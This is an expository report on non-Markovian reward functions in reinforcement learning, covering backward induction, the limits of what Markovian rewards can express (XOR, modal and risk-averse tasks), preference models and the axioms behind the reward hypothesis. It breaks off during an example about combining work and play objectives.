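# Non-Markovian reward functions in reinforcement learning: what they can express and why planning with them is hard

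## Markov decision processes, rewards and histories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that act step by step and try to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number given by a rule that someone has to choose. In the standard theory, the rule depends only on the agent's current state and the action it takes there, and the reward is called Markovian. A non-Markovian reward depends on more of the past. For example, it can reward an agent for visiting two rooms in the right order, or for not doing the same thing twice. Such rewards can express goals that Markovian rewards cannot, but the algorithm that makes small problems easy no longer works on them.

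### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. The finite-horizon version has S states, A actions and a horizon H, the number of steps in one episode. The environment draws a first state s_1. At each step h, the agent sees the state s_h, picks an action a_h and receives a reward r_h(s_h, a_h). The environment then draws the next state with probabilities P_h(s′ | s_h, a_h). These transition probabilities, called the dynamics, are Markovian too, because given the current state and action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on anything earlier. If the states and actions are few enough to list in a table, the problem is tabular.

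A trajectory is the full record of an episode, τ = (s_1, a_1, …, s_H, a_H), and a history is the part of it seen so far. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and the step number, while a history-dependent policy can depend on the whole history. The policy and the dynamics together determine the probability of every trajectory, and the expected return is the average total reward under those probabilities. Planning means computing a good policy when the dynamics and the reward are known.

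### Backward induction

Even a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 4^200 deterministic Markovian policies, roughly 10^120, which is far too many to try one by one. Backward induction finds the best policy without trying them all.

The algorithm starts at the end. At step H nothing comes afterwards, so the best action in each state is the one with the largest immediate reward, and V_H(s) records how large that is. At step H − 1 the algorithm scores every action in every state by its immediate reward plus the average of V_H over the states it may lead to. It keeps the best score as V_{H−1}(s), notes the action that achieved it, and moves back another step. In symbols, with V_{H+1} = 0:

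V_h(s) = max over a of [ r_h(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_h(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) ]

When the recursion reaches step 1, the noted actions form an exactly optimal policy. Jamieson, in *Statistical Reinforcement Learning*, a lecture course at the University of Washington, says this takes on the order of H·S²·A operations. Each of the 20 steps has 10 × 4 = 40 pairs of state and action, and each pair needs a sum over 10 possible next states, which makes 8,000 in total. Little of this work can be avoided. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Algorithms for Finite-horizon Markov Decision Processes*, proved that in the worst case any classical algorithm must look up on the order of S²·A entries of the problem even to get near the optimum.

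Backward induction finds the best of 10^120 policies with little computation because it has to remember only one value and one action per state and step. Suppose the agent is in state s at step h. No later action can change the reward it has already earned, and the probabilities of what happens next depend on s, not on how the agent got there. Two agents that reach s at step h by different routes therefore face the same remaining problem, and the same continuation is best for both. Shimkin (2011), in *Dynamic Programming*, proves that even policies that use the whole history and randomise cannot beat the one that backward induction returns.

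The argument depends on Markovian dynamics and on the total being the sum of past and future rewards. If the total is not a sum, the past can change which future is best.

### Rewards that look back

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove introduced the formal model of decision processes with non-Markovian rewards in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). They kept the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP but made the reward at each step a function of the history instead of the current state. In their example, a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier. They observed that it is usually not hard to find a state space in which a robot's movements are Markovian, but that finding natural Markovian rewards is more of a problem.

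So the dynamics stay Markovian, and only the reward depends on the history. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader model in which the next observation also depends on the entire history, which adds difficulties unrelated to rewards.

Later work often drops the step-by-step payments and assigns a single number R(τ) to the whole trajectory. This is a trajectory-wise reward, the form that Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adopt. Over a finite horizon the change is only one of bookkeeping. Adding up history-dependent step rewards gives an R(τ), and any R(τ) becomes a history-dependent step reward if the agent earns nothing until step H and then the full amount. The ordinary MDP is the special case in which the number splits into Markovian step rewards:

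R(τ) = Σ_h r_h(s_h, a_h)

A reward with this property is additive. If the reward is not additive, the best policy may need memory. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an episode starts in a red room or a blue one. The agent then moves to a grey corridor, and R(τ) is 1 if its action there names the colour of the first room. A Markovian policy must choose that action based on the corridor alone, so it is right half the time, while a policy that uses the history can always be right.

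The usual solution is state augmentation, which adds memory to the state until the reward is Markovian in the enlarged state, so that planning can proceed as before. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011) point out in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* that one extra bit is enough when the reward is given only the first time a goal is achieved. If each state stores the complete history, however, the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon.

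### The bit-string process

Much of the difficulty already appears in the bit-string process, which has one state, two actions called 0 and 1, and H steps. The state never changes, so a trajectory is a string of H bits.

An additive reward on this process has 2H numbers, r_h(0) and r_h(1) for each step h, and planning means picking the larger of the two at each step. A general trajectory-wise reward can assign an unrelated value to each of the 2^H strings, which is more than a million values for H = 20.

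Even over two steps, a reward may not be expressible as a sum of per-step rewards. Suppose each step produces one bit, and let R be 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. If R(xy) were r_1(x) + r_2(y), then R(00) + R(11) and R(01) + R(10) would both equal r_1(0) + r_1(1) + r_2(0) + r_2(1). The first sum is 0 and the second is 2, so R is not additive.

Unlike in the corridor, memory doesn't help the agent in the bit-string process, because nothing is random and the agent can choose a string in advance and play it out. More generally, Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues (2023) state in *Submodular Reinforcement Learning* that in a deterministic MDP with a fixed starting state, the best Markovian policy does as well as the best history-dependent one, provided the Markovian policy can depend on the step number. Any difficulty in planning for the bit-string process must therefore come from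 finding a good string, since storing one takes only H bits.

### Rewards that do not split, and rewards that arrive late

A non-additive reward differs from an additive one that the agent learns only as a total at the end of the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies the additive case. The agent sees which states and actions it went through and receives one score, the sum of an ordinary reward r(s, a) for every step. Once it has worked out the per-step rewards from enough episodes, it can treat the problem as an ordinary MDP and plan in 8,000 operations.

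Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, also give the agent one signal per episode, a label for success or failure, but they assume no underlying Markovian reward. In their model, a trajectory's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns that score into a probability of success. Even if each feature is a sum over steps, the probability is not. The logistic curve is steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so an extra point raises the probability much more when the score is middling than when success is nearly certain. The best policy may therefore need the history, because how much risk is worth taking depends on how well the episode has gone so far.

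The agent in Efroni and colleagues' setting lacks information that it can acquire. With a non-additive reward, the difficulty remains even when the planner knows R(τ) for every trajectory, because the recursion has no step rewards to use. A delayed reward can still be Markovian. A chess program rewarded only for reaching a won final position receives nothing until the game ends, but its reward depends only on the position on the board.

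*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (2021) uses "trajectory feedback" for any single number that arrives at the end of an episode, and separately introduces the assumption that this number is a sum of per-step rewards. That assumption is common in theoretical and experimental work, and a reader who misses it will mistake a theorem about hidden additive rewards for one about non-Markovian rewards. In this report, "trajectory feedback" refers only to how often the agent receives information about its reward.

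### A gradient that does not need additivity

Backward induction is not the only way to improve a policy. Let the policy π_θ have adjustable parameters θ, for instance the weights of a neural network, and let p_θ(τ) be the probability of trajectory τ under it. The expected return is J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ). To find out which change of θ raises J fastest, take the gradient and use the identity ∇p = p ∇log p, which gives ∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ)]. Now p_θ(τ) is a product of the probability of the first state, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the action terms contain θ. The rest vanish:

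∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) · Σ_h ∇ log π_θ(a_h | history up to step h) ]

This is the score-function policy gradient, used in the REINFORCE algorithm. The agent runs its policy, gets one number for the trajectory, and shifts its parameters in proportion to that number to make the actions it took more likely. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

The policy gradient formula does not require the trajectory's reward, R(τ), to be a sum of step rewards. This is often unclear in textbooks. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, defines R(τ) as a discounted sum of step rewards but then derives the formula without using the sum. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, states the formula for a policy that conditions on the interaction history and any function of the trajectory that does not itself contain the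 policy parameters θ. Where step rewards exist, they help reduce noise in the gradient estimate. Kar and colleagues prove a version for history-dependent step rewards in which each action gets credit only for rewards from that step onwards.

A correct gradient does not guarantee a good policy, as the two-bit example shows. Let the policy play 1 with probability p_1 at the first step and p_2 at the second, each with its own parameter. The expected return is p_1(1 − p_2) + p_2(1 − p_1), and the formula gives a gradient of p_1(1 − p_1)(1 − 2p_2) for the first parameter and p_2(1 − p_2)(1 − 2p_1) for the second. If both probabilities are 1/2, both components are zero, so an agent following the exact gradient stays at an expected return of 1/2, although the strings 01 and 10 each earn 1. Here, a small change to the parameters in the right direction is enough for learning to resume.

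Prajapat and colleagues note that estimates from samples have high variance when the only signal is one number per trajectory. Efroni and colleagues warn that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H when exploration is difficult.

### What "hard" means

Claims about the difficulty of planning use terms from complexity theory, the study of how running time grows with the length of a problem's description. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, and P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial algorithm can solve. According to *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (2018), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning in finite-horizon MDPs is P-complete if the horizon H is polynomial in the size of the MDP. P-complete problems are among the hardest in P.

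NP is the class of problems in which a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. "Is there a bit string with reward at least 5?" is in NP if R can be evaluated in polynomial time, since the string itself is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved this.

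PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP, and a PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. The typical example is deciding whether White can force a win in a game, which means that White has a move such that, for every reply by Black, White has another move, and so on until White wins. A single winning line of play doesn't show that White can force a win, because White needs an answer to every reply.

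These terms describe the worst case, so a problem can be hard and still have many easy instances. They also depend on how the reward is written down. If the input is a table with a value for each of the 2^H strings, finding the largest entry takes time proportional to the table's length, so the problem is formally easy. It can be hard when a short formula or program defines the reward instead.

An algorithm that cannot find the exact optimum may still guarantee a fraction of it, called the approximation factor. For example, Prajapat and colleagues reach a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 0.63, under special assumptions on the dynamics, so if the best policy earns 100, theirs earns at least 63. Some papers use the inverse ratio, so larger numbers are worse.

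### From rewards to preferences

A person who watches two trajectories can often say which is better without being able to put a number on either. A preference model connects such answers to a reward. Zhan and colleagues write the probability that a person prefers τ_1 to τ_0 as Φ(R(τ_1) − R(τ_0)), where Φ is some increasing function with values between 0 and 1. The most common choice for Φ is the logistic function, and the result is the Bradley–Terry model:

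P(τ_1 preferred to τ_0) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ_1) − R(τ_0))))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Under this model, people sometimes pick the worse trajectory, mostly when the two rewards are close. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 10 to the reward of every trajectory changes none of the probabilities, and comparisons cannot reveal the absolute level of reward, however many are collected. The formula uses R(τ) only as a whole, so the model applies to both additive and non-additive rewards.

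## Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

As the example of two differing bits showed, every additive reward on two-bit strings satisfies

R(01) + R(10) = R(00) + R(11)

so it cannot pay 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they are equal. Other numbers fare no better. If 01 and 10 both score higher than 00 and 11, the left side is larger than the right, so no additive reward even ranks the four strings correctly. The goal of choosing two different bits is the logical function XOR, or "exclusive or".

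The gap widens quickly as the string gets longer. An additive reward is made up of 2H step rewards, but some are redundant, because adding 5 to both rewards at one step and subtracting 5 from both at another leaves every total unchanged. The totals depend only on the value of the all-zero string and, for each step, the gain from playing 1 instead of 0. An additive reward therefore has H + 1 free numbers, while an arbitrary reward has 2^H, one for each string. For H = 10, that is 11 against 1,024.

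This count exaggerates the loss somewhat, because different numbers can express the same goal. The square of the number of 1s is not additive, but it ranks strings the same way as the number of 1s, which is additive. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats a reward as a notation for a preference over policies, so two rewards mean the same thing if they rank policies the same way. Which goals a Markovian reward can express then depends on how much of that ranking it must reproduce.

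### Three ways to state a task

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguished the task a designer has in mind from the reward that conveys it to an agent. They considered three ways to state a task. A set of acceptable policies divides policies into good and bad. A policy ordering ranks them in more detail but may leave some pairs unranked. A trajectory ordering ranks trajectories of a fixed length, so it can state a goal such as reaching the exit safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point in under twenty.

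The agents act forever, and a reward received t steps into the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is below 1. Policies and rewards depend on the state but not on the step number. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if they all have the same expected return from the start state and every other policy has a lower one. A looser definition requires only that each acceptable policy have a higher expected return than every unacceptable one.

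The bit-string process shows how much the two versions differ. Under an additive reward, the agent can choose the best bit at each step independently. Each step is therefore fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or free, so the strict version admits 3^H possible sets of best strings. For H = 2, that is 9 of the 15 non-empty sets, while the looser version admits 13, all except {01, 10} and {00, 11}. For H = 4, the strict version admits 81 of the 65,535 non-empty sets and the looser one admits 1,881.

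Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds of task includes at least one that no Markovian reward can express in some environment. Their main example is again XOR, in an environment with two states and two actions. The acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both of them optimal also makes the other two policies optimal, and changing the dynamics or the discount factor does not prevent this. Abel and Ho's informal restatement of the theorem, that every finite environment has a task that no Markovian reward can express, is too strong. An environment with one state and two actions has only two policies, and a Markovian reward can favour either policy or make them equally good.

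Skalse and Abate (2024) generalize the example in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A set of policies is the complete set of optimal policies for some Markovian reward exactly when it can be described by listing the allowed actions in each state. The lists are independent, so the actions allowed in one state cannot depend on what the agent does in another.

For the same reason, no Markovian reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid, another of Abel and colleagues' examples. The four acceptable policies are always left, always right, always up and always down. If the agent may start in any cell and all four policies are optimal, then every direction is optimal in every cell, so aimless wandering is optimal too. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Abel and colleagues (2021) describe a robot that should go all the way round a block, either clockwise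 or counterclockwise. Both directions must be optimal in each cell on the circuit, so a robot that shuttles between two neighbouring cells does as well as one that completes the circuit.

A designer can still get acceptable behaviour with a Markovian reward. If either direction will do, the designer can reward only the clockwise one. Skalse and Abate point out that a Markovian reward can single out any one deterministic policy that depends only on the state, by giving a reward of 0 for the action that policy would take and −1 for any other. They care about the whole order because an agent in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal policy, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies it might end up with. Sometimes, though, no Markovian policy is good enough, as in the corridor where the agent has to name the colour of the first room.

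### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also found an algorithm that decides whether a suitable Markovian reward exists and constructs one if it does. It works because a policy's value is linear in the reward. Let ρ_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. Then

V(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ_π(s, a) · R(s, a)

The policy and the dynamics determine every ρ_π(s, a), so the only unknowns are the S·A rewards. Requiring one policy to have a higher value than another gives a linear inequality in these rewards. All the inequalities can therefore be combined in a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity under linear constraints. For a set of acceptable policies, the constraints require these policies to have equal values and each competing policy to have a value at least ε lower, and the program maximises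 ε. If the maximum is positive, the solution is a reward that expresses the task; otherwise, no Markovian reward expresses it.

For XOR on two-bit strings, the constraints are R(01) = R(10) = v, R(00) + ε ≤ v and R(11) + ε ≤ v. Adding the two inequalities gives R(00) + R(11) + 2ε ≤ 2v. But by additivity, R(00) + R(11) = R(01) + R(10) = 2v, so ε cannot be positive.

There are A^S deterministic policies, too many to compare one by one. The program therefore requires only the fringe policies to be worse than every acceptable policy. The fringe consists of the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each differs from only 8 others in exactly one state. Constraining the fringe is enough because of a classical fact about MDPs: any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing the action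 in one state at a time, without losing value at any step. If such a path starts at an acceptable policy, it cannot leave the acceptable set, because the first policy outside would be in the fringe and therefore worse. So the optimum is acceptable. A path that starts at an unacceptable policy must then enter the acceptable set at some point, and the last policy before it does is in the fringe. The starting policy is no better than that fringe policy, so it is worse than every acceptable one.

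The algorithm's running time is polynomial in the size of the environment and the length of the task's description. That description can be very long, since a full policy ordering lists A^S policies. The algorithm also requires that rewards can be any real number. Abel and colleagues show that if every reward must be 0 or 1, deciding whether any reward function fits a given policy ordering is NP-hard.

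### How often tasks are inexpressible

Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and running the linear program on each set. The environment usually had four states, three actions, random dynamics and a discount factor of 0.95, and a set usually contained two policies. They separately varied the number of states, the number of actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the dynamics, the number of acceptable policies, and how much those policies differed from each other.

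In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible. More sets were expressible under the looser criterion, which does not require the acceptable policies to have equal value. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew, and fell markedly as the acceptable policies became more spread out.

Under a Markovian reward, the optimal actions in one state don't depend on which optimal actions the agent chooses in other states, so the number of optimal policies grows with the number of states in which the acceptable policies differ. Suppose only two policies are acceptable, they differ in k states, and the agent visits all k states whichever policy it follows. If both policies are optimal, then so is any policy that copies the first in some of the k states and the second in the rest, which makes 2^k optimal policies. When k = 1, these are the two acceptable policies, but when k = 4 there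 are 16, and 14 of them are unacceptable.

Abel and colleagues caution that the trends may be specific to the environments they chose. Random sets of policies are also a poor model of what people want, because the acceptable policies for a real task usually share a purpose. The experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are not rare, but a designer cannot use it to estimate how likely the next task is to be inexpressible.

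The theory also assumes that policies are deterministic and that the designer cannot change the state space, so the agent gets no extra memory. Allowing random policies adds more inexpressible tasks. For example, Skalse and Abate note that no Markovian reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because if that policy is optimal, so is always playing rock.

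Comparing policies by their start-state value produces one trivial counterexample, in which an acceptable and an unacceptable policy differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. The two behave identically, so they earn the same reward. XOR is a more serious obstacle, because Abel and colleagues report that it remains inexpressible even if the acceptable policies have to be better than the unacceptable ones from every state.

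### Several objectives, risk and possibility

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) and *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), for example, approach the general question through axioms about preferences. Skalse and Abate instead took three families of tasks that people often care about and asked when a Markovian reward can rank all policies, including stochastic ones, in the same order as the task.

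The first family of tasks has several objectives. Suppose a truck delivers one load of food a day for ten days, going to village A with probability p each day and otherwise to village B. The expected number of loads is 10p for A and 10(1 − p) for B. A planner who cares about the worse-off village ranks policies by the smaller of these two numbers, so p = 1/2 is best, and p = 0 and p = 1 tie for last. No weighted sum of the two numbers gives the same ranking, because a weighted sum is linear in p and so is either highest at p = 0 or p = 1, or the same for every p.

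Skalse and Abate consider objectives that rank policies by their expected returns on several Markovian rewards. They prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards does. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes the planner's rule, strict priorities among the rewards, counting how many expected returns reach a threshold, and maximising one expected return while keeping another above a minimum.

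The second family involves risk aversion. Many people would take a guaranteed 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model this by averaging a concave function of the outcome, such as the square root, which gives the guaranteed 5 a score of about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. A Markovian reward would produce the same caution only if its step rewards added up to the square root of the old total. For two-bit strings that earn one point for every 1, the square roots are 0 for 00, 1 for 01 and 10, and about 1.41 for 11. Step rewards cannot add up to these values, because the values for 00 and 11 would then need to have the same sum as those for 01 and 10, but the sums are about 1.41 and 2.

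Skalse and Abate's theorem is more general. If γ is at least 0.5 and two Markovian rewards rank all infinite sequences of state-action pairs in the same order, one return equals a positive constant times the other, plus a constant. Neither the square root nor any of the standard risk-averse functions has that form.

The proof uses ties between sequences of actions. Suppose three actions earn 0, 4 and 9 per step. If γ ≥ 0.5, some sequence of the 0 and 9 actions earns exactly as much as repeating the 4 forever, because the weights γ^t can add up to any number between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). A second reward with the same ranking must preserve this tie, so it must also place the middle action four ninths of the way from the lowest reward to the highest.

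Infinite sequences are essential here. Over two steps, rewards of 1 and 2 for the bits rank the strings in the same order as rewards of 1 and 3, but scaling and shifting cannot turn the totals 0, 1, 2, 3 into 0, 1, 3, 4. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their result can fail when the environment rules out most sequences, as a tree-shaped one does. They reply that a designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to exploit this, and that the resulting reward would not carry over to another environment.

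Skalse and Abate call the third family modal tasks, because these tasks concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". Suppose two buildings have the same rooms, but the storeroom door opens from both sides in the first and locks behind whoever enters in the second. The agent then has to avoid the storeroom only in the second building. A Markovian reward can express the task in either building, with a penalty for entering the storeroom in the second, but no single Markovian reward works in both. Skalse and Abate prove the same for every modal task that really depends on the dynamics.

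They consider this a serious limitation, because reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments the designer does not know. It matters less for planning, because a planner who knows the dynamics can work out which rooms allow a return and then write a Markovian reward.

### What a trajectory-wise reward repairs

A trajectory-wise reward can express XOR, a full circuit in either direction, and any complete ranking of finitely many trajectories, since one can number them from worst to best. It can also express the risk-averse agent's objective, with R(τ) equal to the square root of the total. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective and found that the same approach, applying some function to an additive total and averaging the result, can express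 everything that an arbitrary trajectory-wise reward can. For example, if the bits of a three-bit string are worth 4, 2 and 1, every string has its own total between 0 and 7, and the function can assign any value to each total. Subramani and colleagues concede that this encoding is hardly practical for long trajectories, because the totals soon need more digits than a computer stores.

A trajectory-wise reward can capture only part of the rule for the planner with two villages. Consider a policy that flips a coin on the first day and sends all ten loads to whichever village wins. Each village can expect five loads on average, so the policy counts as perfectly balanced under the planner's rule, even though one village always gets nothing. The rule therefore ranks this policy above both always serving A and always serving B. No trajectory-wise reward can reproduce that ranking, because the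 coin-flipping policy's expected reward is the average of the other two policies' expected rewards, and an average cannot exceed both. The planner probably wanted a reward equal to the smaller of the two villages' deliveries within the episode, which is trajectory-wise and gives the coin-flipping policy zero.

Markovian rewards also cannot express thresholds on probabilities. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting a certain trajectory to occur with probability at least one half, while being indifferent to how far the probability exceeds that. If a reward favours the trajectory, the expected return keeps rising as the trajectory's probability goes from one half to one, so the reward cannot capture this indifference.

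A Markovian reward also cannot express strict priorities. Suppose safety comes first and speed only breaks ties, so that a safe, fast policy is better than a safe, slow one. If the fast policy then has any probability of causing an accident, however small, it becomes worse than the slow one. But a small enough probability changes its expected reward so little that it still exceeds the slow policy's. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) represents such priorities with a reward of two or more components, compared in order of importance. If there are only finitely many policies to compare, an ordinary Markovian reward can express the priorities by giving safety a large enough weight.

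A trajectory-wise reward R(τ) does not help with modal tasks. An agent that walks into the storeroom and stays there produces the same trajectory in both buildings, so it receives the same reward in both.

### Enlarging the state

In all these examples, the problem may be that the state is too small, which state augmentation could fix. If the state in the two-bit problem includes the first bit, a Markovian reward can give 1 at the second step for a different bit. For the robot on its circuit, the state needs to include which way it set off and how far it has come. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as keeping just enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward back into a Markovian one. In that paper's mining example, the agent receives a reward of 1 at the marketplace if it collected gold beforehand and 1.1 if it collected platinum, so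 the machine has to record which metal it was.

Any trajectory-wise reward over a finite horizon becomes Markovian if the state stores the whole history. Abel and colleagues nevertheless kept the states fixed because they wanted to know what a reward can express in a given environment. They also doubted that rewards over general histories are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length.

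In the bit-string process there are 2^h histories of h bits, so an agent that remembers everything may have to choose a bit in any of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(H−1) = 2^H − 1 different situations. For H = 10 that is 1,023 states, where the original process had one. Some goals need far less memory. To reward strings with an even number of 1s, the agent only has to store whether the count so far is even or odd, so two states suffice for any H. In general, though, a reward can depend on the whole history, and backward induction then has to go through all 2^H − 1 states.

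If a reward on whole trajectories cannot express a task, adding more of the history to the state does not help, because the sum of the step rewards is still a single number that depends only on the trajectory.

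## Which preferences need rewards over whole histories

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which says that having a goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of the numerical reward an agent receives. XOR is a counterexample if the reward must be Markovian and the state is fixed, but a trajectory-wise reward expresses it easily. Whether the hypothesis is true therefore depends on which rewards are allowed and how a goal is defined. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues define a goal as a ranking of the things that might happen, without mentioning rewards, and then ask which rankings a reward can reproduce.

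### From a ranking to a reward

Since outcomes can be random, the ranking has to cover lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. Write pA + (1 − p)C for the lottery that runs A with probability p and C otherwise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such rankings in the 1940s:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is as good as the other.
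- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Independence is the least obvious axiom. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins. Both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives the apple and the other the banana. Under independence, this person prefers the coin with the apple. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by imagining that the coin has already landed but nobody has looked. If it shows tails, the choice makes no difference, and if it shows heads, the apple is better.

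Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a ranking satisfies the four axioms exactly when each history h has a utility u(h) such that higher-ranked lotteries have higher expected utility. If there are finitely many histories, the best can have a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other history is then the probability p at which it is as good as a gamble that yields the best history with probability p and the worst otherwise. The utilities are unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

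A utility on complete trajectories is a trajectory-wise reward. So if only finitely many trajectories are possible, trajectory-wise rewards can express exactly the rankings of lotteries that satisfy the four axioms.

Bowling and colleagues also split the utility into step rewards. If h·t is the history h followed by the transition t, the reward for that transition is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Summing these rewards cancels every intermediate utility and leaves the utility of the full history minus that of the empty one. For XOR, let u be 1 for 01 and 10 and 0 for every other history of at most two bits. The reward for a second bit of 1 is then 1 if the first bit was 0, and 0 if the first bit was 1.

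Under the four axioms, the reward hypothesis is true as long as the reward can depend on the history. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing such a reward generally requires remembering the entire past, which an agent or observer with limited resources may be unable to do.

### The axiom behind Markovian rewards

For a reward that depends only on the latest transition, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A be the lottery in which transition t happens first and A follows. Each transition has a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and for all lotteries A and B, the two mixtures below must be equally good:

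[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A

The axiom mentions only lotteries, but it is easier to read in utilities:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

Putting the same transition before any two futures thus multiplies their difference in value by γ(t). Suppose a fair coin decides between a good day and a bad day, and one of them must come after an hour's wait. If γ(t) = 1 for the wait, it doesn't matter which day is delayed, even if the good day is far better. If γ(t) is below 1, it is better to delay the bad day.

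XOR violates this axiom. After a first bit of 0, a second bit of 1 is better than a second bit of 0, so γ(0) · [u(1) − u(0)] must be positive. After a first bit of 1, a second bit of 1 is worse, so γ(1) · [u(1) − u(0)] must be negative. Neither discount can be negative, so u(1) − u(0) would have to be both positive and negative.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a ranking satisfies all five axioms exactly when there are a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), both depending only on the transition, such that

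u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

and expected utility reproduces the ranking. The proof is short. Set u to 0 for the empty history and let B be the empty history in the equation above. The result is u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t) · u(A), so r(t) is the utility of t on its own. Conversely, if the formula holds, u(t·A) − γ(t) · u(A) equals r(t) for every A, which gives the axiom back. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

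The ranking determines the discount as well as the reward, so the designer doesn't choose the discount separately. If a transition t has utility 2 and t twice in a row has utility 3, then 3 = 2 + γ(t) · 2, so γ(t) is 0.5. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, a discount of 1 gives a plain total, and a discount of 0 ends an episode.

However, a Markovian reward need not be additive when the discount varies from transition to transition, because an early transition can change how much later rewards count. Subramani and colleagues note that the theorems throughout this line of work allow such variation, while the standard model has a constant discount.

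Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh had already found a closely related result. Their main axiom, memorylessness, means that the past never changes which of two futures is better. Together with the first four axioms, it gives the same formula, except that the factor in front of u(h) can be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues show that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number.

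A factor above 1 makes sense if, for example, playing 1 earns one point and playing 0 earns nothing but doubles everything earned afterwards. The strings 00, 01, 10 and 11 are then worth 0, 2, 1 and 2 points. This reward is not additive, because 00 and 11 total 2 points while 01 and 10 total 3, and an additive reward would make those totals equal. Planning is still easy because earlier doublings multiply the value of every continuation by the same positive number. They don't affect which continuation is best, so backward induction works. If V_n is the most the agent can earn in n remaining steps, ignoring earlier doublings, then V_0 = 0 and V_n is the larger of 1 + V_{n−1} and 2V_{n−1}. This gives V_1 = 1, V_2 = 2, V_3 = 4 and V_20 = 524,288.

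Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity, to get plain sums. Additivity forces every factor to be 1. XOR violates even memorylessness, because the first bit decides which second bit is better.

### Combining work and play

A combination of objectives can break the fifth axiom even if each objective satisfies it. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example about procrastination. Every day, an agent either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day of delay, because the pleasure is mostly in the present. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later. The agent values a plan by adding the discounted totals for work and play.

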